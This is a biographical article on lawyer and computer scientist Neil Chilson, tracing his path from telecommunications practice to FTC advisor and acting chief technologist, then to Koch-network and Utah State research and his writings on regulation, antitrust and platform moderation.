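# Neil Chilson: a career in technology policy, from the Federal Trade Commission to the Abundance Institute

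## How did Neil Chilson get from computer science to telecommunications law?

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who heads artificial intelligence (AI) policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit think tank in Salt Lake City, Utah, that promotes emerging technologies. He argues for limited AI regulation aimed at specific problems and for a federal law that would override state AI laws. Earlier he practiced telecommunications law, worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, and held research posts in industrialist Charles Koch's philanthropic network and at Utah State University. He has testified about AI to both houses of Congress. His written statement to a House Energy and Commerce hearing, Chilson (2026), is dated 30 June 2026.

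| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| Before about 2008 | Bachelor's degree in computer science, Harding University |
| | Software developer, Alltel Information Systems |
| | Master's degree in computer science, University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign |
| | Law degree, George Washington University; law clerk at Public Knowledge and at Stein, McEwen & Bui |
| About 2008 to January 2014 | Associate, Wilkinson Barker Knauer |
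| January 2014 | Attorney advisor to FTC Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen |
| July 2017 | Acting chief technologist, FTC |
| From 2018 | Senior research fellow, Charles Koch Institute, then a post at its parent network, Stand Together |
| By 2023 | Senior research fellow, Center for Growth and Opportunity, Utah State University |
| From 2024 | Abundance Institute, where he became head of AI policy |

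The later dates are easy to document. *About Neil*, the biography submitted with his April 2025 testimony to Congress, dates his arrival at the FTC to January 2014. *Neil Chilson*, the FTC's page on him as a former official, dates his appointment as acting chief technologist to July 2017. He had two employers for part of 2024, when BBB National Programs' *Neil Chilson*, a conference listing, described him as "Senior AI Advisor" at the Abundance Institute and still a fellow at Utah State.

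There are many such biographies, but they are not fully independent of one another. *About Neil*, *Neil Chilson* (a speaker biography from his time at the Charles Koch Institute) and the biography that the Senate Rules Committee published all include, in almost the same words, the claim that he worked on nearly every major technology case and report at the FTC. They probably all come from one text that he or an employer supplied.

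Chilson himself is the main source for his youth and his reasons for changing fields. He discussed them in a June 2025 podcast interview with Jason Lloyd, managing editor of the science policy quarterly Issues in Science and Technology, published as *Neil Chilson Helps Turn Knowledge Into Benefits for Humanity*. Lloyd said at the start that they were longtime friends who rarely discussed work. Chilson was recalling events from about twenty years earlier, and Lloyd did not press him on them. That interview is the only source for the book that caught his imagination as a boy, the ethics class, the record company's letter, the Stanford waiting list and his reasons for changing fields. Little of what he said is flattering to him, which is some reason to believe it.

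### Computers and chaos

The book was *Chaos*, James Gleick's popular account of the science of unpredictable systems. Chilson told Lloyd that part of the attraction was laziness, because it took very little code to draw a beautiful fractal, a figure that shows new detail at every magnification. A program to draw the most famous one, the Mandelbrot set, treats each point on the screen as a number *c*, starts with *z* = 0, and repeatedly applies a single rule, replacing *z* with *z*² + *c*. If the values stay small, the program colors the point black. If they grow toward infinity, it chooses a color according to how fast they grow.

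He says Gleick's book taught him that some systems are more than the sum of their parts, and that nobody who intervenes in such a system can be sure how large the effect will be. He combines two separate ideas here. The second is the butterfly effect, which can occur even in a system with few parts. Near the edge of the Mandelbrot set, a change in the tenth decimal place of *c* can decide whether the values stay small or grow without limit, though the whole system is one line of arithmetic. A mechanical watch has many parts but behaves very predictably. Together, the two ideas describe the kind of complex system he later wrote about in his book *Getting Out of Control*, one that people can influence but have only limited control over. He told the story of Gleick's book after writing his own, so he may have given it more importance in hindsight than it had for him at the time.

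Chilson studied computer science at Harding University in Searcy, Arkansas, then earned a master's in it at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Neither the FTC nor *About Neil* dates his degrees or mentions a thesis. He began his career as a software developer at Alltel Information Systems, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*. The company profile *Alltel Corporation* describes Alltel as a telephone company in Little Rock, Arkansas, with a subsidiary that processed information for the financial industry. If he worked for that subsidiary, his job probably did not involve telephones.

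Chilson was probably a graduate student at Illinois in the early 2000s. He says he went to law school straight from graduate school, and an American law degree normally takes three years. If he then went directly to the firm that employed him from about the start of 2008, he entered law school around 2004. This timing also fits his memory of students at Illinois copying music and sharing it across their dormitories.

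### A letter from a record company

File sharing raised a legal question about ordinary computer science: whether copyright law allowed people to write or run software that moved a song from one student's computer to another's. Chilson had a professional reason to think about this because he was teaching a class in computing ethics at the time, though he did not tell Lloyd whether he was the instructor or an assistant. Soon afterward, a record company sent him a cease-and-desist letter, a private demand to stop doing something, usually backed by the threat of a lawsuit. Such a letter does not establish guilt, since no court has reviewed the matter. Chilson remembers finding the letter interesting, but he has not named the company or described what he had done.

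Other technologists also moved into law. *What Was IP Law Like in the 90s?* (Milano, 2026) describes how the fights over Napster, the first big file-sharing service, led some technologists to think seriously about intellectual property, including Jef Pearlman, who became a law professor. To Chilson, the people doing the most interesting work on these questions seemed to be in law school, so he went there instead of heading to the West Coast, as a computer science graduate might have.

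Chilson might have ended up on the West Coast, but Stanford put him on its waiting list and he went to George Washington University in Washington, D.C. When Lloyd asked whether he had picked the city to be near federal policymakers, Chilson said he really hadn't. He now thinks that living there did a lot to make him a policy lawyer, and that he perhaps should have been more deliberate about the choice. He doubts that a young person with the same interests needs to take the same path. He told Lloyd that it has become much easier to learn the skills of policy and advocacy without getting a law degree or living in Washington, and that many newcomers to AI policy have done neither, though they lack tacit knowledge of how policymaking works at first.

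Chilson began to pick up that knowledge in two junior posts. When the FTC promoted him in July 2017, ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, reported that he had been a law clerk at Stein, McEwen & Bui and at Public Knowledge. Law clerks of this kind are students or recent graduates who research and draft under the supervision of lawyers, rather than working for a judge. Stein, McEwen & Bui was an intellectual property firm, which matched the interest that had brought him to law school. Public Knowledge is a nonprofit advocacy group that works on telecommunications, media and intellectual property.

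Neither Chilson nor Public Knowledge has given an account of his work there, but another student, John Bergmayer, described his own summer there in 2007 for Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center at the University of Colorado. Bergmayer wrote quick research memos and posts for the group's blog, and attended meetings with congressional staff and with commissioners of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies. If Chilson's work was similar, he saw the same few people work on both copyright and telecommunications policy.

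### Why he gave up on copyright

Chilson says he quickly discovered in law school that changing copyright or patent policy meant fighting in Congress to change a statute. He reckoned this would take ten years against wealthy opponents, and "you're probably going to lose to Disney." In 1998, a few years before he started law school, Congress had added twenty years to the term of copyright, a change Disney had lobbied for. Chilson admits that he did not feel strongly enough about the issue to spend ten years on it.

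Congress had passed broad telecommunications statutes and left the FCC to fill in the details, which it did largely by rulemaking, or setting general rules in advance. In a rulemaking, the agency first publishes a proposal and explains its reasons. Anyone may then send in written comments by a deadline, and the FCC usually sets a second deadline for replies to those comments. In the meantime, lawyers and lobbyists visit the commissioners and their staff to argue in person. Finally, the commissioners vote on a rule, which binds every company it covers, and opponents may ask a court to strike it down.

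In March 2010, while Chilson was in practice, the FCC (2010) published plans to tighten its own procedures, including the rules on those private visits, because people who had not been in the room could not know what was said unless somebody wrote it down. It asked for comments by 10 May and replies by 8 June, so a lawyer had about three months to read the proposal, draft a response and answer the other side's comments.

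This appealed to Chilson, who told Lloyd that one could get something done in six months instead of the ten years he estimated for Congress. He also said that rulemaking left more room to argue about what would be a good idea and didn't require as much deep legal analysis. But his six months covers only the comment cycle, and a contested rule can take far longer from start to finish. One such rule requires mobile carriers to let customers of other carriers use their data networks on commercially reasonable terms. The FCC opened the proceeding in 2005 and released the data rule in April 2011. Verizon Wireless challenged it in court the following month, and the judges upheld it on 4 December 2012, according to the FCC's list of pending cases (FCC, 2012). The whole process took seven years, not much less than his estimate for Congress. Agency work did offer him a steady supply of smaller disputes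 in which a young lawyer's filing would get an answer fairly soon.

The main alternative to rulemaking is case-by-case enforcement, in which an agency applies a general legal standard to particular conduct after the fact, through investigations and lawsuits. The FTC does much of its work this way, enforcing a law that bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices without listing them. FTC staff investigate a company, the commissioners vote on whether to bring a complaint, and the company settles or contests the complaint. Any resulting order binds only that company, though its competitors' lawyers will read it closely.

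Suppose the maker of a phone app sells records of where its users have been. An agency could respond by writing a rule on location data for every app, including future ones. Or it could bring an enforcement case, which would examine whether this company deceived its users by doing something different from what it told them. A rule tells everybody in advance what is allowed, but the people who write it have to guess at the future. An enforcement case starts from known facts, but the company, and sometimes its customers, find out too late what was allowed. The FCC and the FTC each use both methods. The FCC also fines companies that break its rules, and the FTC can issue rules of its own, although Congress has made the procedure slow for most of them.

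### Six, seven or eight years of practice

Chilson practiced at Wilkinson Barker Knauer, a Washington firm that specializes in telecommunications law. The legal directory Chambers now ranks the firm in the top band for the city in *Telecom, Broadcast & Satellite* and notes how many of its lawyers once held senior posts at the FCC and the FTC. Chilson was an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner. The FTC says he handled "a wide variety of telecommunications and privacy matters", and BBB National Programs adds cybersecurity.

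When Chilson left on good terms, Wilkinson Barker Knauer (2014) put out a short statement calling him a rare lawyer with graduate degrees in both law and computer science, and praising his grasp of both the engineering and legal sides of internet policy. Firms do tend to praise colleagues who are leaving for a regulator. Neither the statement nor the FTC's biography names a client or filing, so we know his field but not which companies he represented or what he argued for them. This matters a little when reading his interview, where he remembers telecommunications policy as a place to think hard about good ideas, because an associate at a private firm spends much of the day working on ideas that serve the client.

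Sources give three figures for how long this lasted. The firm's statement, dated 2 January 2014, puts his time there at "the past six years". The Charles Koch Institute's speaker biography, from about four years later, gives seven years of telecommunications law. In the 2025 interview, Chilson said that he "did telecom policy for about eight years" before the FTC. The firm's figure deserves the most trust because his employer gave it the week he left, and it puts his start at about the beginning of 2008. Chilson's figure need not contradict it, since he was counting years in the field rather than at the firm and may have included Public Knowledge or part of law school. He may also have been rounding.

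He says he was invited to join the FTC. In January 2014 he became an attorney advisor, a lawyer on the personal staff of FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen.

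## What did he do at the Federal Trade Commission?

For three and a half years Chilson advised Ohlhausen on how to use her vote. The FTC has five commissioners when every seat is full, and they decide by majority vote. An attorney advisor reads the recommendations of the agency's investigators, hears from the lawyers on the other side, and helps write the commissioner's speeches and dissents. According to the FTC, Chilson worked on cases, reports and "advocacies", which are comments the agency sends to other public bodies about competition. When he changed jobs in 2017, the FTC described him as Ohlhausen's principal advisor on technology, privacy and data security.

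Very little of this work has his name on it, so it is hard to separate his views from hers.

### Regulatory humility

Ohlhausen joined the commission in April 2012, and President Donald Trump made her acting chairman in January 2017. She called her approach "regulatory humility". The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), an industry group whose president interviewed her in 2018, defined it as "recognizing the inherent limitations of regulation and acting in accordance with those limits."

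Ohlhausen explained what this meant for privacy in *Painting the Privacy Landscape*, a September 2017 talk to communications lawyers. She preferred case-by-case enforcement because officials don't have to predict the future, which is hardest where technology changes fast and people want different amounts of privacy. Companies, advocates and courts react to each case before the next one. She compared the FTC's 500 or more privacy and data security cases to the dots in a pointillist painting, and called the process "emergent" and adaptive. She argued that government does the most good when it stops substantial injuries instead of spending money to prevent hypothetical ones.

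In a footnote, Ohlhausen thanked Chilson for his "important contributions" to the speech and described the views as her own. The discussion of emergence sounds like Chilson, who later wrote *Getting Out of Control*, but she did not specify what he had contributed.

Some business advocates thought her account was too favorable to the agency. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), a legal group that favors free markets, told the FTC that its data security work amounted to "arbitrary enforcement" and undermined the little guidance it gave. Most companies settle, so judges seldom rule on whether the FTC read the law correctly.

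### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, with a separate test for each. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company made a claim, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that anybody lost money.

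Unfairness requires more proof. Under the statute, which the law firm Alston & Bird quotes, the practice must cause or be likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers". Consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

If the phone app that sells records of where its users have been promised to keep them private, the FTC can call the sale deceptive. If the company promised nothing, the FTC probably needs the unfairness test, and must explain how the sale injured people. That is easy if a stalker bought the records and followed someone home. If a shoe company bought them to choose where to advertise, the answer depends on whether losing control of the information counts as an injury by itself. A narrow definition of injury would put many silent data sales beyond the FTC's reach, while a broad one would put nearly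 every company that collects data at risk of a lawsuit.

Ohlhausen called this kind of harm "informational injury" and found five types in past cases. The most common was the broken promise, as when the advertising company Turn allegedly kept tracking people who had opted out. The second was financial loss, including the time victims spend cleaning up after identity theft. The third was a threat to health or safety. The FTC had evidence that stalkers and abusive former spouses used phone records sold by a company called Accusearch. The fourth was unwarranted intrusion, as when hidden software on rental computers photographed people at home. The fifth was damage to reputation, though the FTC had never brought an unfairness case on that ground alone.

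The FTC's case against the ride-hailing company Uber shows the strength and the weakness of her approach. The agency announced a settlement over Uber's privacy and security promises in August 2017, then withdrew it and proposed a tougher one on 12 April 2018, as WSGR Data Advisor (2018), a law firm's newsletter, reported. In between, the FTC learned of another breach, which Uber had known about since November 2016. Intruders had reached unencrypted files that included more than 25 million names and email addresses and 600,000 names with driver's license numbers, according to JD Supra's *Don't be a Dummy*.

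The new order required Uber to report future breaches to the FTC and covered how the company designed and tested software, according to Hunton's *FTC Revises Its Security Settlement with Uber*. The FTC could fit the remedy to what had gone wrong without writing a rule for every company that stores data. But the order came seventeen months after Uber discovered the breach, and the first settlement had missed it. Chilson would later compare an AI bill to the consent orders that result from such settlements.

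### Acting chief technologist

Nextgov's *FTC gets new chief technologist* reported that Ohlhausen appointed Chilson acting chief technologist in July 2017 to succeed Lorrie Cranor, who had returned to Carnegie Mellon University in January after a year at the agency. He was to advise Ohlhausen and the commission on the FTC's use of technology, the technical side of its cases, and its policy recommendations. The FTC also put him in charge of its effort to understand informational harms.

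As acting chief technologist, Chilson held the post provisionally. Later biographies often omit "acting", including the one from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, which calls him "the Chief Technologist". His provisional status is little evidence of his abilities, because many of the agency's other leaders were also provisional. The FTC's *Organization Chart* from August 2017 lists the chairman, the general counsel and the heads of all three bureaus as "acting", and shows three of the five commissioners' seats as vacant.

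His technical training is easiest to see in *A Lesson from Uber* (Chilson, 2018), which he published on the FTC technology blog on the day of the revised Uber settlement. In it, he explained why companies neglect the systems on which engineers write and test software. He compared such a system to a bank under construction, where nobody locks the inner doors before the walls are up, so the fence around the site has to be sound. Engineers also like to test with real customer records, because invented ones lack the errors and oddities of real data. He likened this to storing gold in the half-built bank.

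In a post, Chilson advised companies to remove data fields they did not need, limit who could see the rest, and check code for passwords before making it public. Lawyers at other firms quoted the post in *Don't be a Dummy*, as part of a warning to companies in general.

### The informational injury workshop

The FTC held its workshop on informational injury on 12 December 2017. Beforehand, the FTC (2017) asked the public what kinds of injury follow from privacy and security incidents, how to measure them, and how businesses and consumers weigh the risks of sharing information against the benefits. Ohlhausen hoped the answers would help the agency choose its cases. In her *Remarks at the FTC Informational Injury Workshop* (2017), she gave special thanks to four staff lawyers and economists for organizing the workshop. Chilson was not among them, so the event was not his alone, even though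 the subject was in his portfolio.

Speakers began the day with examples. According to the FTC transcript, Pamela Dixon of the World Privacy Forum described a woman in Utah who lost custody of her children because an impostor had obtained medical care in her name. Other speakers discussed false entries in medical files and doxing, which means publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them.

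Chilson moderated the next panel with Maneesha Mithal, an FTC privacy official. To draw out the disagreement, Chilson read a story one sentence at a time, and five experts raised their hands when they thought somebody had suffered an injury, according to the transcript (FTC, 2017). In the story, a pharmacy tracks shoppers to decide how to display greeting cards. It then begins to measure interest in HIV tests and sells the totals. A marketing company combines the totals with other data to guess who bought what, and aims advertisements at a man named Carl Consumer. Then it advertises HIV tests to Carl's friends and mentions that he bought one. His insurer raises his rates, and his employer fires him.

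Michelle De Mooy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, raised her hand at the greeting cards. She said shoppers do not expect a store to track their phones, and nobody had asked Carl. James Cooper, a law professor at George Mason University, raised his when the marketing company singled out individuals. Geoffrey Manne of the International Center for Law & Economics doubted that anyone could identify an injury before the advertisement named Carl. Even then, he said, Carl's sexual partners might benefit from knowing. Chilson told the panel there were no wrong answers and did not give his own answer. He was more interested in people's reasons for drawing the line than in where they drew it.

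Mithal then read a story about a company that stores Social Security numbers. The other two panelists were Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy at Carnegie Mellon, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown.

| What has happened | Who first saw an injury or violation here |
|---|---|
| A flaw exposes the company's network, but nobody has broken in | Acquisti, Ohm |
| An intruder gets in but takes no consumer data | De Mooy |
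| An intruder gets in and may have taken data | |
| The data appear on the dark web, with no sign of fraud | Cooper |
| Someone uses the data for fraud | Manne |

Ohm, who had once run computer networks, objected to the story itself. He said that a company that feels sure an intruder took nothing is naive or lying, and he wanted the government to investigate the company at the first step.

Privacy advocates argued against waiting for injury because consumers bear losses that nobody can prove. De Mooy said that collecting data creates the risk of all later harms, and that people cannot avoid a database they have never heard of. Many people she spoke to had not heard of the credit bureau Equifax until it lost their records. Acquisti added that fraud may come months or years after a breach, when it is nearly impossible to tell which company leaked the data. Courts dismiss many data-breach lawsuits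 for lack of provable harm, so Ohm wanted the FTC to act where those suits fail. On a later panel, Katie McInnis of Consumers Union called for wider rulemaking powers so that the agency could act before injuries occur, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Hosts Workshop Highlighting Consumer, Industry, and Law Enforcement Perspectives* (2017).

Manne replied that everything raises some risk. A drugstore that serves one more customer makes an accident there slightly more likely, and nobody calls that an injury. If each new use of data could bring a lawsuit, he said, companies would stop trying things that people might turn out to like. Cooper preferred to forbid harmful uses of data, such as insurers setting rates by HIV status, and leave collection alone. He cited research on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Without that information, some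 employers had apparently guessed at applicants' records from their race, and called back far fewer young Black men.

Manne's reply works well against the idea that any collection of data is an injury. It is less convincing against Acquisti's point, because people still suffer from harms that nobody can trace. The statute also already covers practices "likely" to cause injury, so the FTC can act on some risks before any harm occurs. It remains unclear how large a risk must be. Cooper gave the example of a breach that raises a person's chance of harm from 1 percent to 3 percent. This triples the risk, but 97 people in 100 will not be harmed. He did not know which fact should matter more to a regulator.

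Ohlhausen gave her conclusions two months later in her *PrivacyCon 2018 Opening Remarks*. She accepted that injury goes beyond money but thought some of the panel's definitions "would sweep in nearly any information collection." She also conceded that not everything that matters can be measured, which limits how far an agency can rely on measurement to choose its cases.

Hunton (2018) reports that FTC staff published their paper on the workshop on 19 October 2018, when Ohlhausen was no longer in charge. Staff reported no agreement on when government should step in, but they said participants agreed on some things to consider: how sensitive the information is, how a company will use it, and whether it identifies anyone. These make a useful checklist, but they would not have settled the argument about Carl. VanDruff and Cahill (2026), in *FTC's "Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits" Workshop*,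 report that the FTC held another workshop on measuring consumer injuries on 26 February 2026, with Acquisti again among the speakers.

### Bitcoin and the Blockchain Working Group

Chilson's other documented project was an internal Blockchain Working Group, which he announced on the FTC blog in March 2018. A blockchain, the technology behind bitcoin, is a record of transactions that many computers keep together without a bank or other central authority. The group aimed to build staff expertise by sharing resources and inviting outside experts, to coordinate enforcement cases inside and outside the agency, and to consider how the technology might affect consumers and competition.

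On the same day, the FTC announced a lawsuit against four people who had allegedly promoted fraudulent chain referral schemes, in which participants pay to join and expect to profit by recruiting others. CoinDesk's *US Trade Regulator Launches Blockchain Working Group* named the operations as Bitcoin Funding Team, My7Network and Jetcoin. The FTC had sued over such schemes for years, but never over one that used cryptocurrency. Chilson argued that swindlers disguise old tricks with new technology, and that an agency that knows the tricks can recognize them.

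He expected cryptocurrency to affect the FTC's work in other ways. Hackers would demand ransoms in it, defendants might hide money in it, and some frauds would depend on the technology itself. But he also saw possible benefits, such as better protection against identity theft, and he warned that established companies might use regulation to hold back new competitors.

The group's results are harder to find. The Knight First Amendment Institute's biography credits him with establishing the group but names nothing it produced. It is certain only that he kept his post at the agency for some weeks afterward, so he may have had little chance to direct the group's work.

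### Speaking for himself

Chilson gave the clearest statement of his own views from this period on 27 March 2018, in a webinar hosted by USTelecom, a trade group for broadband companies. The FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic or charging for priority, and had left much of the policing to the FTC. Critics doubted that the FTC understood networks well enough. Next TV's *FTC CTO* reported that Chilson, who made clear that he was not speaking for the agency, disagreed. He thought that knowing how a practice could hurt consumers or competition was more important than knowing exactly how the technology worked.

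When asked whether the FTC could ban paid priority, he pointed to a 2007 FTC report that recommended judging such deals case by case. He did not expect a large number of complaints, but admitted that if the agency brought cases against internet providers, it might bring fewer of other kinds. His hosts had welcomed the FCC's decision, so the audience was friendly. But this time he was explicitly giving his own opinion, and he applied to his old field the same principle that Ohlhausen had applied to privacy.

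The FTC's *Organization Chart* of 16 April 2018 still lists Chilson as acting chief technologist. His biographies do not give the month he left. Joseph Simons took over as chairman on 1 May, and advisors chosen by one chairman often leave when another arrives, so Chilson probably left that spring.

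## What did he work on at the Charles Koch Institute, Stand Together and Utah State University?

Chilson went next to the Charles Koch Institute, a research and education group in the philanthropic network that Koch founded. He probably started in 2018. On 2 April 2019, when his old post had been empty for about a year, the radio host Wood interviewed him as a fellow of the institute in *The FTC has no chief technologist as it weighs big tech investigations* (Wood, 2019). Asked whether the FTC should fill the post, he said that was up to the chairman. When Wood reminded him that he had left and could give his opinion, he said the agency needed technical people throughout its bureaus, but he wasn't sure the expertise had to be in the chairman's office.

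It is hard to say when Chilson moved from the institute to its parent network, Stand Together, because the two shared staff. Silicon Flatirons' speaker biography *Jesse Blumenthal* lists Blumenthal as vice president for technology at both. Chilson was using a Stand Together email address in August 2021, but a podcast the next month still introduced him as a fellow of the institute. His work probably changed little with the move.

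### Research and grants

As part of that work, he wrote about technology policy and "guided policy and grant decisions", according to *Neil Chilson, Former Chief Technologist at the Federal Trade Commission*, the Center for Growth and Opportunity's announcement of his next job. So he was arguing for certain policies while helping to decide which other groups received money to study them.

The groups his employer funded included the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. Sarah Oh disclosed the funding at the start of the institute's podcast interview with him, *Does Big Tech Need its Own Regulator?*. Neither she nor her colleague Scott Wallsten gave the amount or said whether Chilson had played any part in the grant.

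Critics of the Koch network argue that its money shapes the research it pays for. They often cite George Mason University, which in 2018 released old gift agreements that had given donors, including Koch's foundation, a say in choosing and evaluating some professors. The university's president conceded that the agreements fell short of proper academic independence. The network usually answers that it pays for debate. When the Charles Koch Foundation gave the Chicago Council on Global Affairs $1.9 million for work on foreign policy, Will Ruger, a foundation adviser and vice president of the Charles Koch Institute, praised "robust and inclusive debate" about America's role in the world.

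A funder can influence debate by choosing people who already agree with it, without dictating their conclusions. Chilson defended case-by-case enforcement while he was still at the FTC, so that opinion did not come from Koch money. The money paid him to develop the opinion and gave him some influence over who else received funding.

### The case against a new regulator

The first major idea he opposed was a federal agency just for technology companies, which he thought would be a disaster. In an October 2019 article for the Washington Post, Chilson listed several proposals for such an agency. Scholars at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center wanted a Digital Authority to oversee matters from mergers to online addiction. Two members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wanted a privacy agency with 1,600 employees.

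He made the argument at greater length in 2020, in a chapter for a report by the Global Antitrust Institute. In it, he weighs the main promised benefit of four proposals, expertise, against their main risk, regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. He told the Technology Policy Institute that any agency can be captured, but that a specialized one is more vulnerable. The companies it regulates care intensely about each decision, while the burden is spread over millions of people who have little reason to pay attention.

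Chilson's best evidence about regulatory capture came from his own experience. His friends who advised FCC commissioners were always meeting companies that wanted to shape a rule, while at the FTC, he said, "the only time we met with industry people was when we were suing them." This shows where lobbyists go, but not whether they succeed. He added that capture can happen without bad intent. Rules written around existing companies may not allow for a newcomer with a different kind of business, as Uber and Airbnb found.

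He distinguished expertise in making and enforcing rules, which many agencies have, from expertise in a particular industry, which is scarce. An agency can build the second kind only if the industry can be defined. One proposal covered the consumer-facing digital activities of companies with "significant strategic market status", which by his reading would include Walmart and Target. He also saw a dilemma for the reformers. If the big technology companies are all in one industry, they presumably compete, which weakens the claim that each is a monopoly. If each has a market to itself, it is unclear what a single agency would be expert in.

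This argument is a little weaker than it sounds. The FCC regulated both telephone companies and broadcasters for decades, though they sold very different things. Chilson allowed that companies in different markets might be similar enough to share a regulator, but he thought most of the proposals had not shown this.

Scott Morton and Zingales, two economists behind the Stigler Center proposal, replied to the Washington Post article. They accepted that capture was a real drawback but said it applies to every agency. By Chilson's logic, they wrote, the country should abolish the Food and Drug Administration because drug companies have some influence over it. They argued that he had counted one drawback of regulation and none of the benefits. A digital regulator, they said, could set standards for moving data between competing services, act faster than courts, and study data that Google and Facebook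 shared only with friendly researchers.

That was a fair criticism of the article. The chapter partly addresses it by taking expertise seriously, but does less to address the points about speed and access to data. The two sides were also closer than the word "disaster" suggests. Scott Morton and Zingales were willing to put the new authority inside the FTC and rotate staff through it to limit capture, and Chilson noted that the Stigler Center's own summary recommended starting there.

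Phil Verveer, who co-wrote another proposal that Chilson reviewed, argues that new technologies need specialized oversight. He points out that Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission for railroads and the Federal Aviation Administration for air transport, according to the Benton Institute's *Phil Verveer*. Chilson draws the opposite lesson from this history, citing trucking as an industry that used its regulator, also the Interstate Commerce Commission, to keep out competitors.

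### Antitrust and free speech

Even without creating a new agency, Congress could break up the largest platforms under antitrust law, which protects competition. By 2019 politicians in both parties wanted to do this, partly because Republicans complained that Facebook and Twitter removed too much speech and Democrats complained that they removed too little. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University commissioned 12 papers on the subject for a meeting that November. According to the institute's *New Essay Series*, two of them cautioned against using anti-monopoly tools at all, including one Chilson wrote with his colleague Casey Mattox.

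Chilson and Mattox (2020), in *[The] Breakup Speech*, assume for the sake of argument that the harms are serious, but think more competition would not cure them because users want incompatible things. No single soda can satisfy both devoted Coke drinkers and devoted Pepsi drinkers, yet nobody concludes that the soda market lacks competition. Many people who want looser moderation also want a huge mixed audience, so the small platforms that already offer looser moderation do not satisfy them. Breaking up Facebook, they argue, would give people who want to say vile things more places to say them.

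They then turn to antitrust law, under which a plaintiff claiming monopolization must define a market, show that the company has power in it, and show exclusionary conduct, meaning conduct that holds back rivals without competing on merit. Removing a user's post does nothing to a rival. Courts also judge business conduct by its effect on consumers, a test lawyers call the consumer welfare standard. Some reformers wanted to loosen that standard so that antitrust could address political power and speech.

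Chilson and Mattox reply with historical examples. President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to hold back an antitrust case against the television networks because "I'm trying to get something out of the networks." An aide called the pending case "one hell of a club." President Lyndon Johnson allegedly told the publisher of the Houston Chronicle, who also ran a bank, that the government would approve the bank's merger only if the paper supported him.

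These are good reasons to fear giving officials more discretion, but they are weaker evidence that the consumer welfare standard prevents abuse. Chilson and Mattox themselves mention that Donald Trump promised to block a merger involving CNN's parent company and that the Justice Department later sued to stop it, long after courts had adopted the standard. A president can threaten a company even with a case he would probably lose, because the investigation alone is expensive.

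Others disagreed with them for different reasons. Genevieve Lakier, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that breaking up the companies might reduce their political influence and so make them easier to regulate in other ways, though she expected the effect to be modest. From the right, the Federalist Society's *Big Tech and the Conservative Paradox* proposes using existing antitrust law as "a wrench, rather than a hammer", and cites a case in which the Supreme Court treated the First Amendment as a reason to enforce antitrust law. Lakier's argument is harder for Chilson and Mattox to answer, because it does not depend on competition improving moderation.

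### Platforms that govern like states

A year later, Chilson (2021) gave his own answer to the moderation problem in *Seeing (Platforms) Like a State*, which borrows from the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied how grand government plans went wrong. Scott's key term is "legibility", which means making a society easy for outsiders to read. For example, people in a village where everyone knows everyone can do without surnames, but a government that wants to take a census may force them to choose some. Any such scheme records only what serves its purpose and ignores everything else that people know.

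Chilson thinks digital technology has made daily life far more legible, and that this explains much of the public's anger at technology companies. Scott had described four conditions under which large plans turn into disasters. On a podcast, *How to Govern Internet Platforms* (Chilson, Burrus and Powell, 2021), Chilson reversed them into advice for companies and governments alike:

- Don't oversimplify the system you are trying to manage.
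- Make changes in small steps.
- Limit the central authority's power to impose its categories.
- Give the people affected ways to push back.

His model is Reddit, where volunteers run thousands of separate forums under their own rules, such as requiring people in a knitting forum to talk about knitting. Facebook, by contrast, had about 30,000 moderators applying common rules to users all over the world, including places where no moderator knew the language. When one of the hosts, Aaron Ross Powell, objected that nobody can judge billions of posts case by case, Chilson agreed that no central body could. He wanted communities and individual users to make most of the decisions. He admitted in an earlier interview that this approach lets some harms happen and requires people to tolerate content that bothers them.

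Other writers have used similar ideas to reach different conclusions. Paul Gowder, in *The Enterprise of Platform Governance Development*, a chapter of a 2023 book, argues that governments should help platforms build something like a state's capacity to govern. *Seeing Like a Platform*, a book Petter Törnberg co-wrote, warns that complexity science offers a vision of self-organized society but also "enables new forms of domination and control". Reddit is a reasonable test of that warning because its volunteers write local rules, but the company owns the site and can overrule them.

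### *Getting Out of Control*

Several of these ideas went into his book, which came out on 23 September 2021. In the newsletter post *'Getting Out of Control' available September 23*, Chilson wrote that parts of the book's policy framework came from the Scott paper, and that its two policy case studies were privacy and content moderation. He had first promised the book for December 2020. It began as an awkward mixture of public policy and self-help, and a workshop at the Institute for Humane Studies, which supports classical liberal scholars, gave him the theme of leadership to connect the two.

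The book is about emergent order, a pattern that arises from many individual actions with nobody in charge. One of its examples is "the wave" at a sports stadium, where a few people stand up and raise their arms, their neighbors copy them, and the motion travels around the arena. Somebody starts the wave, but nobody can steer it once it is moving. Chilson argues that cities, economies and human bodies work in a similar way. "There's very little we actually can control and that's okay," he said on The Federalist's *Can Government Keep Up With Big Tech* (2021).

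He draws six principles from this, which he summarized for the Institute for Humane Studies. The first four are that people should expect complicated results even from simple actions, stop trying to control what they can't, be humble, and push decisions down to those who have the relevant information. The last two are that people should improve themselves, which also influences those around them, and that they should learn from constraints and choose them well. By constraints he means habits and institutions, including families, churches and governments. He added the last two principles because he worried that readers would conclude that nothing they did mattered.

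For a leader, this means setting an example and improving how an organization learns. A manager can make a meeting mandatory but can't make people pay attention. If attendance is voluntary, the manager at least finds out whether the meeting is useful. For governments, Chilson recommends small steps and the case-by-case enforcement that Ohlhausen had favored, though he accepts that rules can give businesses some certainty and prevent harm.

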